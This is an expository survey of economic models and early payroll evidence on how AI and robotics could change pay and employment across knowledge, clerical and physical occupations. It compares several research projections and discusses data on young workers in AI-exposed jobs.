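Scarce capital does more harm to pay for physical work when automation is what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so", meaning only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces. Suppose an insurer pays its staff $5 to handle a phone call, and AI can handle the call for $4.80. The staff lose $5 in pay, but the insurer saves only 20 cents. If AI costs $1 instead, the staff lose the same $5, but the insurer saves $4, which it can pass on as lower premiums, leaving customers more to spend on things like roof repairs. The expensive AI also uses almost five times as much computing per call, so it pushes up the rent on capital more.

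Korinek and colleagues give an approximate formula for how easily the economy must be able to add capital for AI to raise average pay. In the substantial scenario, the elasticity of capital supply must be above about 1.3. It would have to be above about 2.4 if AI took over 90 percent of the work it touched, no new tasks appeared, and the saving per task stayed the same.

Pay for physical work would not rise in the case where compensating knowledge workers would take 84 percent of a 7.2 percent gain in GDP. This case combines the inputs above with an elasticity of capital supply of 1 and displaced workers who struggle to change occupation. Workers' total income falls by 4.3 percent of the GDP the country would have had without AI.

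These figures imply that knowledge workers lose about 6 percent of GDP and other workers gain a little under 2 percent. More people share that gain, so by the pay equation each of the other workers earns only about 1 percent more than without AI. Physical workers are hardly better off, even though robots do none of their work and few office workers have joined them.

### An argument that automation raises average pay

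Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that further automation would raise average pay in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, even as labour's share of income fell.

Automation reduces the labour share and raises output, so the average wage rises if the gain in output outweighs the fall in the share. Autor and Kausik assume a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, meaning that twice as many workers and machines produce twice as much. They prove that the labour share that gives the highest wage then depends only on capital per hour worked. If the actual share is above that level, automation that lowers the share raises wages.

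To estimate where countries stand, they fitted a standard production function to American data for 1954 to 2019 and to data for eleven other countries from 1995 onwards. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labour share, for example from 60 to 59.4 percent of income, goes with an average wage about 2.4 percent higher. They attribute about 16 percent of American real wage growth over the period to the falling labour share. In the other countries the share rose slightly, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6 percent.

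In Korinek and colleagues' rerun, by contrast, the labour share in the extreme scenario falls from 60 to 41 percent with an elasticity of capital supply of 1, and average pay falls too. The two results rest on different estimates of how much extra output the economy gets for each percentage point of income that moves from workers to capital. Autor and Kausik infer this from past decades, while Korinek and colleagues derive it from assumptions about how much AI saves. If AI replaced workers but raised productivity only a little, past experience would be too optimistic a guide.

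The estimates also depend on the units used to measure labour. Autor and Kausik's formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, and measuring labour in minutes instead, with the same fitted coefficient, reverses the sign of the American result. The theorem does not depend on these units, but the 2.4 percent figure is weak evidence about what AI will do.

Autor and Kausik state two other limits. They would expect wages to fall along with the labour share if the cause were companies gaining market power. Average pay can also rise while pay falls in some sectors, so their result doesn't show whether electricians or accountants would gain.

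*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also finds, using a model fitted to data, that automation can raise wages while reducing the labour share. In the same model, wages fall if AI and workers are perfect substitutes, so the effect on wages again depends on how easily AI can replace workers.

### When robots do the physical work

Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics and say this is largely why their projections stop in 2030. If robots could do the work of roofers or warehouse staff, they would affect pay as extra workers would.

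The pay equation gives a rough estimate of how many robots would cancel the gain in other workers' pay. In the extreme scenario, the robots would have to add labour equal to about 18 percent of the original workforce in those occupations. About 60 million Americans work in them, so that is the work of about 11 million people. If each robot ran around the clock and replaced three workers, it would take about 3.6 million robots. In the substantial scenario, where the gain is much smaller, about 600,000 would be enough.

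Current deployment is far below either figure. *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, reports that American companies installed 38,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11 percent. Car makers bought 13,500 of them. At that pace, installing 600,000 robots would take about 16 years. Worldwide, IFR (2026) counts 5 million industrial robots in use, with more than 600,000 installed in 2025. Most of these machines stay in one place and repeat a fixed set of movements, so they are useful in a car plant but not in a customer's attic.

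Robots that work outside factories are spreading faster than factory robots, from a smaller base. IFR reports that shipments of professional service robots rose 24 percent in 2025, to almost 250,000. Transport and logistics robots made up 117,000 of these, so workers who move goods in warehouses will probably face competition before plumbers do.

Humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people and could in principle use the same tools and stairs, are the fastest-growing kind, but counts of them vary widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists counts for the first half of 2026 that range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a higher figure from the head of a Chinese industry body, who said manufacturers were putting robots to work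 on trial factory lines.

Counterpoint Research counted about 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of the year. Its total for the first nine months is more than 38,000, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). More than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, nearly 50 percent above the quarterly average for the first half. If shipments kept growing that fast every quarter, manufacturers would ship millions a year by 2030. Few products sustain such growth for long, and a shipped robot may still do little useful work. In May 2026, the IFR wrote in *China Makes “AI-Powered Robots” Core of New Five-Year Plan* that it did not expect mass adoption of humanoids in factories or homes in the near or medium term. It expected wide use of AI in industrial robots to take five to ten years.

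Kording and Marinescu use price trends to argue that robotics will advance more slowly than AI. The average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, adjusted for inflation, and the decline is slowing. They estimate that the price of AI for a given task halves about every six months. At that rate, AI prices fall fivefold in about 14 months, compared with 30 years for robots.

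The price argument is weaker if the main thing robots lack is intelligence. In a comment on Kording's blog post, a reader argued that better AI would then speed up robotics almost as much as office work, and pay would fall everywhere. The comment is not evidence by itself, but the price argument does depend heavily on what is holding robots back. Better software could make millions of existing robots useful at once if their bodies can do the work, whereas physical workers have much longer before robots compete with them if the obstacle is hands, batteries and maintenance.

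Kording and Marinescu reply that their model would still apply after robots took over some physical work. The physical sector would become a "human domain" of tasks that machines can't do profitably or that the law reserves for people. Wages would fall to zero only if that domain disappeared, which they consider unlikely because complex robots are expensive and regulation could raise their cost further. A smaller human domain would still be more crowded, because displaced office workers and drivers would compete for the same jobs.

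### When displaced workers stop spending

The Anthropic model leaves out the possibility that layoffs cause a recession. This matters for physical workers because many of their customers work in offices. An analyst who loses a job, or expects to, puts off remodeling the kitchen, eats at home and keeps the old car.

Under the pay equation, for other workers' pay to fall back to its no-AI path in the extreme scenario, total spending would have to fall about 13 or 14 percent short of what the economy could produce. That is more than three times the fall in American GDP during the 2008 financial crisis. In the substantial scenario, a shortfall of about 3 percent would be enough, so an ordinary recession could hide or cancel the gain. Employers rarely cut pay quickly, so much of the damage would probably appear as unemployment among builders, cooks and drivers.

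Spending might hold up, because the income knowledge workers lose goes to someone else. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. Building that much equipment and property takes many electricians, construction workers and drivers, whose wages support other businesses. Investment on this scale could replace office workers' lost spending while it lasted. Spending is most at risk if owners of capital save their gains without funding new projects, or if the building boom ends before displaced workers have found new jobs.

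Even if total spending did not fall, its mix would change. Data-centre construction raises demand for electricians but does little for hairdressers or for cooks near half-empty offices. In Korinek and colleagues' model, these workers all earn the same wage, so pay could fall for many physical workers even if the average rose as projected.

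## Models that project wages occupation by occupation

In the model by Korinek and colleagues, a tax accountant and a shop cashier earn the same wage before AI arrives and see the same percentage change afterwards. Other economists' models have a separate wage for each occupation, and some have one for each worker. These models can project whether AI would widen or narrow pay gaps within knowledge work, and where people would go when an occupation shrinks. They mostly project smaller differences between desk work and physical work than the extreme scenario does, and their projections differ for scientists, engineers and people with strong social skills.

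### A formula for one occupation's pay

Carpena and Galle model employers who combine workers and AI in each occupation, customers who choose how much of each occupation's output to buy, and workers who take the job in which they would earn most. Together, these choices lead to a formula:

change in relative pay = (σ − ψ) / (σ + κ − 1) × change in relative cost

Both changes compare one occupation with another and are in logs. Cost means the cost of a unit of what the occupation produces, such as a translated page, whether people or AI do the work. The three letters are elasticities:

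- σ (sigma) measures how readily employers replace workers with AI as AI becomes cheaper. Korinek and colleagues use the same letter for substitution between tasks, which is closer to ψ here.
- ψ (psi) measures how much more customers buy when the output becomes cheaper.
- κ (kappa) measures how readily workers change occupation when another one pays better. It has to be above 1.

Suppose AI cuts the cost of a translated page by 20 log points, or about 18 percent, relative to the cost of a bus journey. If σ is 2, ψ is 1 and κ is 1.5, the fraction is 1 / 2.5, or 0.4. Translators' pay therefore falls by 8 log points, or a little under 8 percent, relative to bus drivers' pay.

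With ψ at 1, customers buy enough extra pages to keep their total spending on translation the same. With σ at 2, agencies shift much of that spending to AI, and translators' combined pay would drop by 20 log points if their rates didn't change. But as rates fall, agencies give some pages back to people, and some translators leave for other jobs. Supply and demand balance when pay is 8 log points lower and the number of translators is 12 log points lower, because in this model the relative number of workers changes by κ times the change in relative pay.

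Every row of the table uses the same 20-point fall in cost. Each of the three middle rows changes one value from the starting case. The last row uses Carpena and Galle's average σ, their ψ, and their κ for middle-aged workers.

| Case | σ | ψ | κ | Relative pay (log points) | Relative employment (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −8 | −12 |
| Workers move more easily | 2 | 1 | 5 | −3.3 | −16.7 |
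| Customers buy more | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Customers buy much more | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | +8 | +12 |
| Typical values | 1.95 | 1.34 | 3.6 | −2.7 | −9.7 |

When translators can change occupation more easily, they lose less pay but more of them leave, so a small fall in an occupation's pay may come with a large fall in employment. Whether pay rises or falls depends only on σ and ψ. Pay stays level when the two are equal and rises when ψ is higher, because the extra pages then create more work for people than AI takes away.

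The cost falls partly because translators' pay falls, so the formula links two outcomes rather than a cause and its effect. Carpena and Galle solve this problem by proving that better AI in an occupation always lowers its relative cost. Better AI therefore reduces relative pay whenever σ is above ψ.

The formula gives pay for a fixed amount of skill, so it describes what happens to someone who stays in translation. In this simple version of the model, every remaining translator earns less than before, but average pay in translation does not change relative to bus driving, because the translators who leave are the ones least suited to the work. An economist who compared only average pay in the two occupations would therefore miss the fall in each remaining translator's pay.

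### Projected pay with language models

Carpena and Galle apply a fuller version of the model to nine groups of American occupations. They start from a trial at the Boston Consulting Group in which consultants with access to GPT-4 finished tasks 25.1 percent faster. They then scale that gain by each group's exposure to AI relative to that of management analysts. Administrative workers, with a relative exposure of 0.54, become almost 14 percent more productive, while mechanics and transport workers, at 0.06, become 1.5 percent more productive.

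Real pay rises in every group. Scientific technicians gain the least, at 3.5 percent, followed by administrative workers at 3.6 percent. Machine operators gain 4.6 percent, and mechanics and transport workers 4.8 percent. Technicians gain less than administrative workers despite being less exposed, because Carpena and Galle assume that AI replaces them more readily (a σ of about 2.5 for technicians, against 2.1 for administrative workers).

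Employment changes more than pay does. The technicians' share of employment falls by about 2.5 percent, while the share of mechanics and transport workers grows by almost 1.5 percent. This difference of about 4 points is three times the difference in pay, which fits the estimates of κ of between 2.9 and 4.7, depending on workers' age.

Carpena and Galle's main result, an 8.7 percent rise in real income, comes from an extended version of their model in which people can work longer hours and employers can post more vacancies. Higher hourly pay accounts for about half of the rise, or 4.3 percent. A higher employment rate accounts for about 30 percent of the rise and longer hours for about 20 percent. Unemployment falls because higher productivity makes hiring more profitable, whereas it rises at least slightly in all three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios.

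The gains differ little between people. High-school dropouts gain about 9.3 percent and people with postgraduate degrees about 8.6 percent. Low earners gain slightly more on average, but initial income explains only about 7 percent of the variation between demographic groups.

These results depend on two weak inputs. The consulting trial tested an AI model from 2023, so the assumed gain is probably too small for current systems. Nobody has directly estimated σ for language models, so Carpena and Galle choose a range from 0.9 to 3 based on earlier technologies. They place each occupation within that range according to how often Claude users automate its tasks, which is a poor guide to how much human work AI replaces.

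The finding that nobody loses in real terms also depends on AI affecting most of the economy at once. In a separate simulation, Carpena and Galle improve the machines in a single occupation that accounts for a tenth of spending. Real pay in that occupation falls once σ reaches about 2. If the occupation accounts for a third of spending, pay falls only when σ is high and the improvement is small. A tool that affects only translators can make them poorer because it doesn't lower the price of the other things they buy, such as insurance, software and legal advice. RFBerlin's plain-language summary, *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, adds that pay could fall in some occupations if workers found it hard enough to change occupations, even if the economy as a whole gained.

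### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Carpena and Galle treat the work in an occupation as a whole, so in their model it makes no difference which tasks AI takes over. Autor and Thompson argue that pay rises or falls depending on which tasks automation takes over. Computers took the easy tasks from accounting clerks, whose pay rose while their numbers fell, and the expert tasks from inventory clerks, whose pay fell while their numbers grew.

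In this model, automating some of an occupation's tasks lowers the demand for workers, which reduces both pay and jobs. The remaining tasks also determine how many people qualify for the job, and a change in that number moves pay and employment in opposite directions.

Accounting clerks' wages rose, but their combined pay fell by about 5 percent because there were fewer jobs. Inventory clerks each earned less, though their combined pay more than doubled.

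Autor and Thompson tested the idea more widely by comparing the tasks of 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise a task required by how specialised the vocabulary in its description was. When an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, its wages rose by 18 percent. Wages fell in proportion when expertise fell, and employment moved in the opposite direction to expertise. This measure of expertise would miss skills that people describe in ordinary words, such as calming an angry customer.

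A task can be easy in one occupation and expert in another. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but a core skill for an editorial assistant. Autor and Thompson apply this to programming. AI takes over routine code from senior engineers, who can then spend more time on design, so their pay should rise. For junior engineers, writing working code was the expert part of the job, so their pay should fall and more people without deep technical training should enter the field.

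Payroll data don't yet support the second half of this prediction, because young workers' employment in exposed occupations has fallen relative to their employment in other occupations. AI may have reduced the demand for junior programmers by more than it increased the number of people who could do the work.

In health care, Autor and Thompson expect doctors' pay to fall if AI can make difficult diagnoses, while nurse practitioners could earn more by taking on work that only doctors do now. That depends on licensing rules, which doctors' associations would probably defend.

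### Two people in the same job

*Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026) models how automating the same task can help one worker and hurt another in the same office. Each worker in the model has a separate skill level for each kind of task, and pay depends on those skills, weighted by how much of the job's time each task takes. When AI takes over a task, the worker spends that time on the remaining tasks.

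Suppose a legal job is half reviewing documents and half advising clients. Ana is 20 percent better than average at reviewing and average at advising, and Ben is the reverse. Both earn about 10 percent more than an average colleague. If AI takes over the reviewing, both spend all their time with clients. Ana's advantage disappears and Ben's doubles, although both have the same exposure score. Both also gain or lose from changes that affect the whole occupation, such as lower prices for legal work.

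Freund and Mann estimate workers' skills at 38 kinds of task from the jobs and wages of Americans in a survey that began in 1979. They then assume that language models automate the part of each task that raters judged fully automatable. In their model, moderate exposure raises pay on average because people can concentrate on what they do best, while high exposure lowers it because AI takes over the tasks that attracted people to the job.

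The largest gains and the largest losses both occur among people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Those who lose are trapped, because AI also lowers what they could earn in the jobs they would most likely move to. People who move into a highly exposed occupation tend to gain, since its new mix of tasks suits them better than their old job did.

Analytical skills lose value in this projection, while social skills and skilled manual ones gain. Low earners do slightly better than high earners, but average pay changes by less than 3 percent at every point of the pay scale. The effects are small partly because of an assumption that AI is only just cheap enough to be worth using. This is close to what Acemoglu and Restrepo call so-so automation, so the projection covers how jobs change but leaves out most of the growth that cheaper AI could bring.

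### AI that lowers the skill a task needs

In Freund and Mann's model, the tasks that people still do remain as difficult as before. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, also let AI make those tasks easier, an effect they call *simplification* and add to automation and augmentation. Simplification helps people who were underqualified for a task and does nothing for those who already had enough skill.

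The skill scale runs from 1 to 7. A worker who is one step short of what a task requires is about 4 percent less productive at it, and the penalty rises quickly, to 16 percent at two steps. If AI lowers the skill needed to draft a contract by one step, a trainee who was two steps short becomes about 14 percent more productive, and a paralegal who was one step short becomes 4 to 5 percent more productive. An experienced lawyer gains nothing from the lower requirement, though AI may still speed up the work.

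Althoff and Reichardt had several AI models rate the skills that each of 19,530 tasks requires with and without AI, for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the moderate case, AI automates 22 percent of tasks and cuts the average time people need by about 25 percent. The most common rating is a one-step reduction in required skill. They then model an economy in which workers choose among 93 occupation groups and learn on the job, and they compare that economy before AI with the same economy after everyone has adjusted.

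In the moderate case, average pay ends up 28 percent higher. The ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 24 percent, compared with 13 percent under slow progress and 33 percent under rapid progress. At the very top of the pay scale, gains in the moderate case are close to zero.

Augmentation on its own would raise average pay by 22 percent, and automation on its own would raise it by 8 percent, but neither would change inequality much. Simplification on its own would lower average pay by 3 percent, because people learn most from tasks that are slightly too hard for them. When tasks become easier, workers learn less, and average verbal skill falls from 3.58 to 3.34. But pay gaps narrow because of simplification, and without it inequality would rise slightly.

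Every type of skill loses some of its value. Verbal skill loses the most, and manual and mathematical skills lose the least. Among college degrees, engineering, mechanics and architecture become more valuable relative to others, while law, political science and philosophy become less valuable.

The value of social skills rises in Freund and Mann's model and falls in Althoff and Reichardt's. In Freund and Mann's model, AI takes over information processing and leaves people with more time for clients, colleagues and patients, where social skill counts. In Althoff and Reichardt's, AI can also coach someone through a difficult negotiation, so a less skilled negotiator can compete. Whether social skills gain or lose value depends on how good AI becomes at that kind of coaching and how often people use it.

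The evidence for simplification is suggestive. In trials, less skilled workers have often gained more from AI than skilled ones, as happened among the customer-support agents. Althoff and Reichardt find that since 2022, job advertisements have asked for less expertise in the occupations they expect AI to simplify. But other changes in hiring could produce the same pattern, and the projection relies on ratings from AI models. The only check of individual task ratings against human experts covers one occupation, economists, and used two raters.

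The 28 percent gain also assumes that everyone uses AI and that starting to use it doesn't reduce output. Althoff and Reichardt estimate from data on current use that learning and reorganising would reduce a worker's output by 22 to 28 percent, with the largest loss for people who learn more slowly. With those losses included, average pay rises by only 0.3 percent, and the pay ratio between high and low earners falls by 15 percent instead of 24. The losses should shrink as people gain experience, so the 0.3 percent gain is better read as an early stage and the 28 percent gain as a late one.

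### Advice or independent work

In simplification, AI helps someone who still does the job. Pay could move quite differently if AI does the work alone. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) studies this difference with a model of how firms organise office work. The model ranks people by how much they know rather than by occupation. Less knowledgeable people handle routine cases and pass the ones they can't solve to more knowledgeable colleagues, whose time is scarce.

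An AI system that can only give advice helps the least knowledgeable people most. A junior claims handler can solve harder cases without waiting for a senior colleague, and still has the routine cases to work on. Experts gain less, because AI competes with them as an adviser.

An AI system that can work alone changes the result, and how much it knows becomes important:

- *Basic autonomous AI* knows about as much as the people who handle routine cases. Senior staff switch to supervising AI, which is cheap and plentiful. The least knowledgeable people then compete with AI for routine work and get help from less expert colleagues, so they lose.
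- *Advanced autonomous AI* knows as much as the people who solve the hard cases. The least knowledgeable people gain from its help, and top experts gain from handing routine work to it. Some people in the middle, who used to solve problems for others, move back to routine work.

Total output is higher when AI can work alone, so a government that restricted AI to giving advice might reduce inequality but also slow growth. Ide and Talamàs don't estimate the size of either effect, and their conclusions assume that computing power is plentiful relative to human time.

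Anthropic's usage data suggest that people delegate more to AI when they switch from chat to agents. Most trials of chat assistants tested AI as an adviser, so they may overstate how much AI will help less skilled workers.

### Who gains and who loses

The table shows the results. The percentages cannot be compared between rows because the models cover different periods and measure different things.

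| Model | Workers grouped by | Do best | Do worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Two groups | Trades, transport, food service, care aides (pay 34% above the no-AI path) | All knowledge occupations (pay 11.5% below the path) |
| Carpena and Galle | Nine occupation groups | Mechanics and transport (+4.8%), machine operators (+4.6%) | Scientific technicians (+3.5%), administrative workers (+3.6%) |
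| Althoff and Reichardt, moderate case | 93 occupation groups | Construction, building maintenance (combined pay up about 50%) | Office support, business and finance (combined pay falls) |
| Freund and Mann | Individual skills | People with strong social or skilled manual abilities | People with strong analytical abilities |
| Autor and Thompson | Which tasks AI takes | Jobs that keep their expert tasks, such as senior programmer | Jobs that lose them, such as junior programmer (pay falls) |
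| Ide and Talamàs, autonomous AI | Knowledge | The most knowledgeable | The least knowledgeable if AI is basic, some in the middle if it is advanced |

In all the models that project pay by occupation, clerical work does badly and physical work does relatively well. For technical work, the models project opposite changes in employment, although their occupational groups don't match exactly. In Carpena and Galle's model, employment of scientific technicians shrinks because AI replaces them readily. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, the science and engineering groups gain the most employment and have the largest falls in average pay, because AI allows more people to do these jobs.

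Pay for physical work can rise for different reasons. In the extreme scenario, the number of people in physical jobs grows, but too slowly to meet demand, so pay rises. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, building cleaners and maintenance workers have the largest rise in average pay while their numbers fall. This is probably because simplification opens better-paid jobs to people who would otherwise clean buildings, which makes cleaners scarcer. If simplification were strong, displaced office workers would put less downward pressure on pay in low-skilled physical jobs, because some people would be leaving those jobs.

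### Why the extreme scenario looks so different

*The size of the change.* Carpena and Galle assume much weaker AI than the extreme scenario. Their largest increase in output per worker is 14 percent, in administrative work. In the extreme scenario, knowledge workers in 2030 need only about 55 hours for work that used to take 100, which raises output per worker by roughly 80 percent. In Freund and Mann's model, AI saves almost no money.

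This can't explain Althoff and Reichardt's results. Inequality falls in their rapid case even though AI automates about 37 percent of tasks, more than the 27 percent of human work it takes over in the extreme scenario. One difference is that AI in their model also helps people with the tasks they keep, which accounts for most of the rise in average pay in the moderate case. In the extreme scenario, 90 percent of AI use replaces the worker.

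The other large difference is the time horizon. Althoff and Reichardt's wage projections describe an economy in which everyone has had time to retrain and new workers have entered with AI in mind. The extreme scenario stops in 2030, midway through the transition. Korinek and colleagues' equations also give a higher wage for everyone once workers have moved between occupations. That wage is about 7 percent above the no-AI path, or 30 percent if capital is plentiful, which is close to the 28 percent in Althoff and Reichardt's moderate case. The long-run results therefore don't contradict the extreme scenario, but they are little help in predicting what happens to an accountant who loses a job in 2028.

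The supply of capital also affects the level of pay. Carpena and Galle, like Freund and Mann, assume that employers can get as many machines as they want without pushing up the price. Under that assumption, average pay in 2030 in the extreme scenario would be 30 percent above the no-AI path instead of 10 percent.

Models differ in how easily workers can change occupations. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, changing occupation costs about as much as losing 29 percent of pay for a year. Anyone willing to bear that cost can move, and nobody is ever unemployed. In the extreme scenario, by contrast, employers outside knowledge work are very unlikely to hire a displaced office worker, and almost 18 percent of knowledge workers have no job.

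In the extreme scenario, knowledge workers earn 34 percent less than other workers by 2030. The table gives a rough calculation of how that gap changes if people switch occupations as readily as Carpena and Galle estimate for different ages. It keeps the scenario's loss of knowledge work and demand for other work, and assumes that everyone finds a job.

| How readily people move | Knowledge workers' pay, compared with other workers' pay |
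|---|---|
| Extreme scenario in 2030 | −34% |
| As workers over 46 did | −27% |
| As workers aged 33 to 46 did | −16% |
| As workers under 33 did | −10% |

Even with the youngest group's mobility, the gap is several times the 1.3-percentage-point difference between Carpena and Galle's best-paid and worst-paid outcomes. Most of the remaining difference comes from the larger loss of work that the extreme scenario assumes.

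The mobility estimates are probably too high for this purpose because they describe how workers responded over seven years and count some moves between office jobs. If AI reduces demand in most office jobs at the same time, as Fan's map of related occupations suggests, more displaced workers would have to learn physical work or accept lower pay, and the gap would be closer to the top of the table than to the bottom.

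## What employment and pay data show so far

Economists can compare these projections with almost four years of data collected since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In a large sample of American payrolls, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has kept growing overall, but it has fallen for workers in their early twenties. Economists disagree about how much of that fall AI caused. Pay has moved much less than employment.

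### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who use records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sort occupations into fifths by AI exposure, using ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, then track employment in each fifth by age.

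Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If employment in the exposed jobs had grown as fast as in the others, there would have been 110 young workers in those jobs in 2026 for every 100 in 2022, instead of 89. That shortfall of 21 out of 110 is the 19 percent reported in the paper's latest version. Older workers show no comparable gap.

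Press reports still often cite the 13 percent from the paper's first version, which used data to July 2025. A later version, with data to September 2025, gave 16 percent. Both figures came from a regression that adjusts for changes at each firm, while the 19 percent is a plain comparison of growth rates. The plain comparison already gave a gap of 15 percent in July 2025, so the gap has widened by about 4 percentage points in a year.

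The affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed fifths in 2022. The missing jobs therefore amount to at most 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample, so they barely affect the totals.

Employers adjusted by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell everywhere, at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. Employment declines were also largest in occupations where Claude users mostly hand tasks over to it. An occupation one standard deviation higher on that measure had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower among workers aged 22 to 25, 4 points lower among those aged 26 to 30, and less than 1 point lower among those over 40. Use of Claude as an aid was not linked to job losses in this way.

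### Interest rates, overhiring, remote work and education

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compare young workers who are more and less exposed to AI at the same employer in the same month. This controls for anything that affects the whole firm equally. For example, if software companies, which employ many young programmers, stopped hiring because borrowing became expensive, comparing programmers with warehouse workers would make an effect of interest rates look like an effect of AI.

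These within-firm estimates still point to a decline for young workers in exposed jobs, but their precision depends on which firms the sample includes. They also changed more than the plain comparison did when the researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations. The method cannot remove the effect of a shock that hits one occupation at every firm, such as a worldwide glut of programmers.

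The researchers therefore tested rival explanations one at a time, using firms whose records go back to 2018. For workers aged 22 to 25, the table compares employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in employment growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
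| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 |
| All three | −8 (not statistically distinguishable from zero) |

Interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so they could also explain some of the gap. But the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, are among the least exposed to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. The measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that produce goods, so it may understate how much the recent increases hurt office hiring.

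Overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic explains little of the gap. The estimate hardly changes when computer occupations are excluded and is only slightly smaller when technology firms are. Exposed occupations of all kinds boomed in 2020, when employment of young workers in them rose 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations. That lead had disappeared by November 2022, and young workers' relative employment has since fallen about another 17 points, more than a return to normal would explain.

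Remote work might explain some of the slower growth in jobs exposed to AI, because employers can move remote jobs abroad and new recruits may learn less when their colleagues are elsewhere. However, the payroll data show slower growth even in exposed jobs that are impractical to do remotely, such as bank teller and file clerk. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job postings instead, and according to Gan's *Execution and Evaluation*, the link they found between AI and hiring often shrank to almost nothing once they allowed for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could on payroll data and still found a link with AI, so the difference in results probably comes from the data.

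Education is the most serious alternative explanation for the gap. Adjusting for it halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. Disrupted schooling during the pandemic may have hurt young graduates, in which case part of the gap has nothing to do with AI. Or AI may be best at replacing the textbook knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

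Some of the trend also predates ChatGPT. Gan finds that white-collar occupations that involve producing many first drafts, calculations and records have grown more slowly than others in every period since 2012, with no break after 2022. But that analysis covers workers of all ages, so it would easily miss a change confined to the youngest.

### How far the payroll result applies to the whole country

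ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked how far the result applies to other firms by repeating the comparison with the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey. For 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data and 2 points in the survey, which is indistinguishable from zero.

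The two sources give similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, 23 points in one and 21 in the other. In education, health and public administration, however, exposed young workers are 7 points behind in the payroll data and 25 points ahead in the survey. Part of the difference comes from the Census Bureau's new immigration estimates, which changed the weight given to each survey respondent in 2024. Without weights, the overall gap in the survey is about 5 points. The decline therefore looks real in private offices, but schools, hospitals and government may have hired some of the people those offices did not.

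Studies of new graduates are similarly mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment of graduates from the most AI-exposed majors fell by 5 percentage points at first and their earnings by 13 percent, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment in June, July and August 2026. Recent graduates did no worse than in earlier summers, or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting those who want a job but have stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to their unemployment rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly.

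Both results can be true because Fairlie and Wu count all recent graduates, while the Census paper finds losses among graduates in the most exposed majors. The studies also measure different outcomes, so a computing graduate who settles for a job in a shop counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu but as having lost income in the Census paper.

Newer evidence on AI agents comes from *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026), which measured how closely each listed American company's share price moves with weekly use of AI agents, and took a close link as a sign that agents matter to that company. Companies one standard deviation more exposed by this measure had 2.1 percent lower growth in job postings over the next six months. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable coding agent, the difference was 4.7 percent. It was concentrated in junior and mid-level postings,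 with no significant change for senior ones. AI use in general had no predictive power once the analysis controlled for agents.

Share prices are an indirect measure, since those of technology companies may move with AI use, and these companies also have their own reasons to hire less. Employers can also post fewer job advertisements without hiring fewer people. But the result is a reason to doubt that studies of chatbots up to 2024 describe the effects of the tools companies now use.

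### Denmark and the unemployment figures

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compares people and workplaces that adopted AI chatbots with similar ones that did not, whereas exposure studies compare occupations that AI could affect. It links a late 2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to government records of earnings and hours up to December 2024. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, customer support staff and office clerks.

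A study of Danish workers in 11 occupations found no effect of AI chatbots on earnings, hours or hourly pay, and its estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The result holds in each occupation and among people who used chatbots every day. Rigid hiring or pay rules are unlikely to explain it, because Danish employers can hire and fire about as easily as American ones and most of these workers negotiate pay every year.

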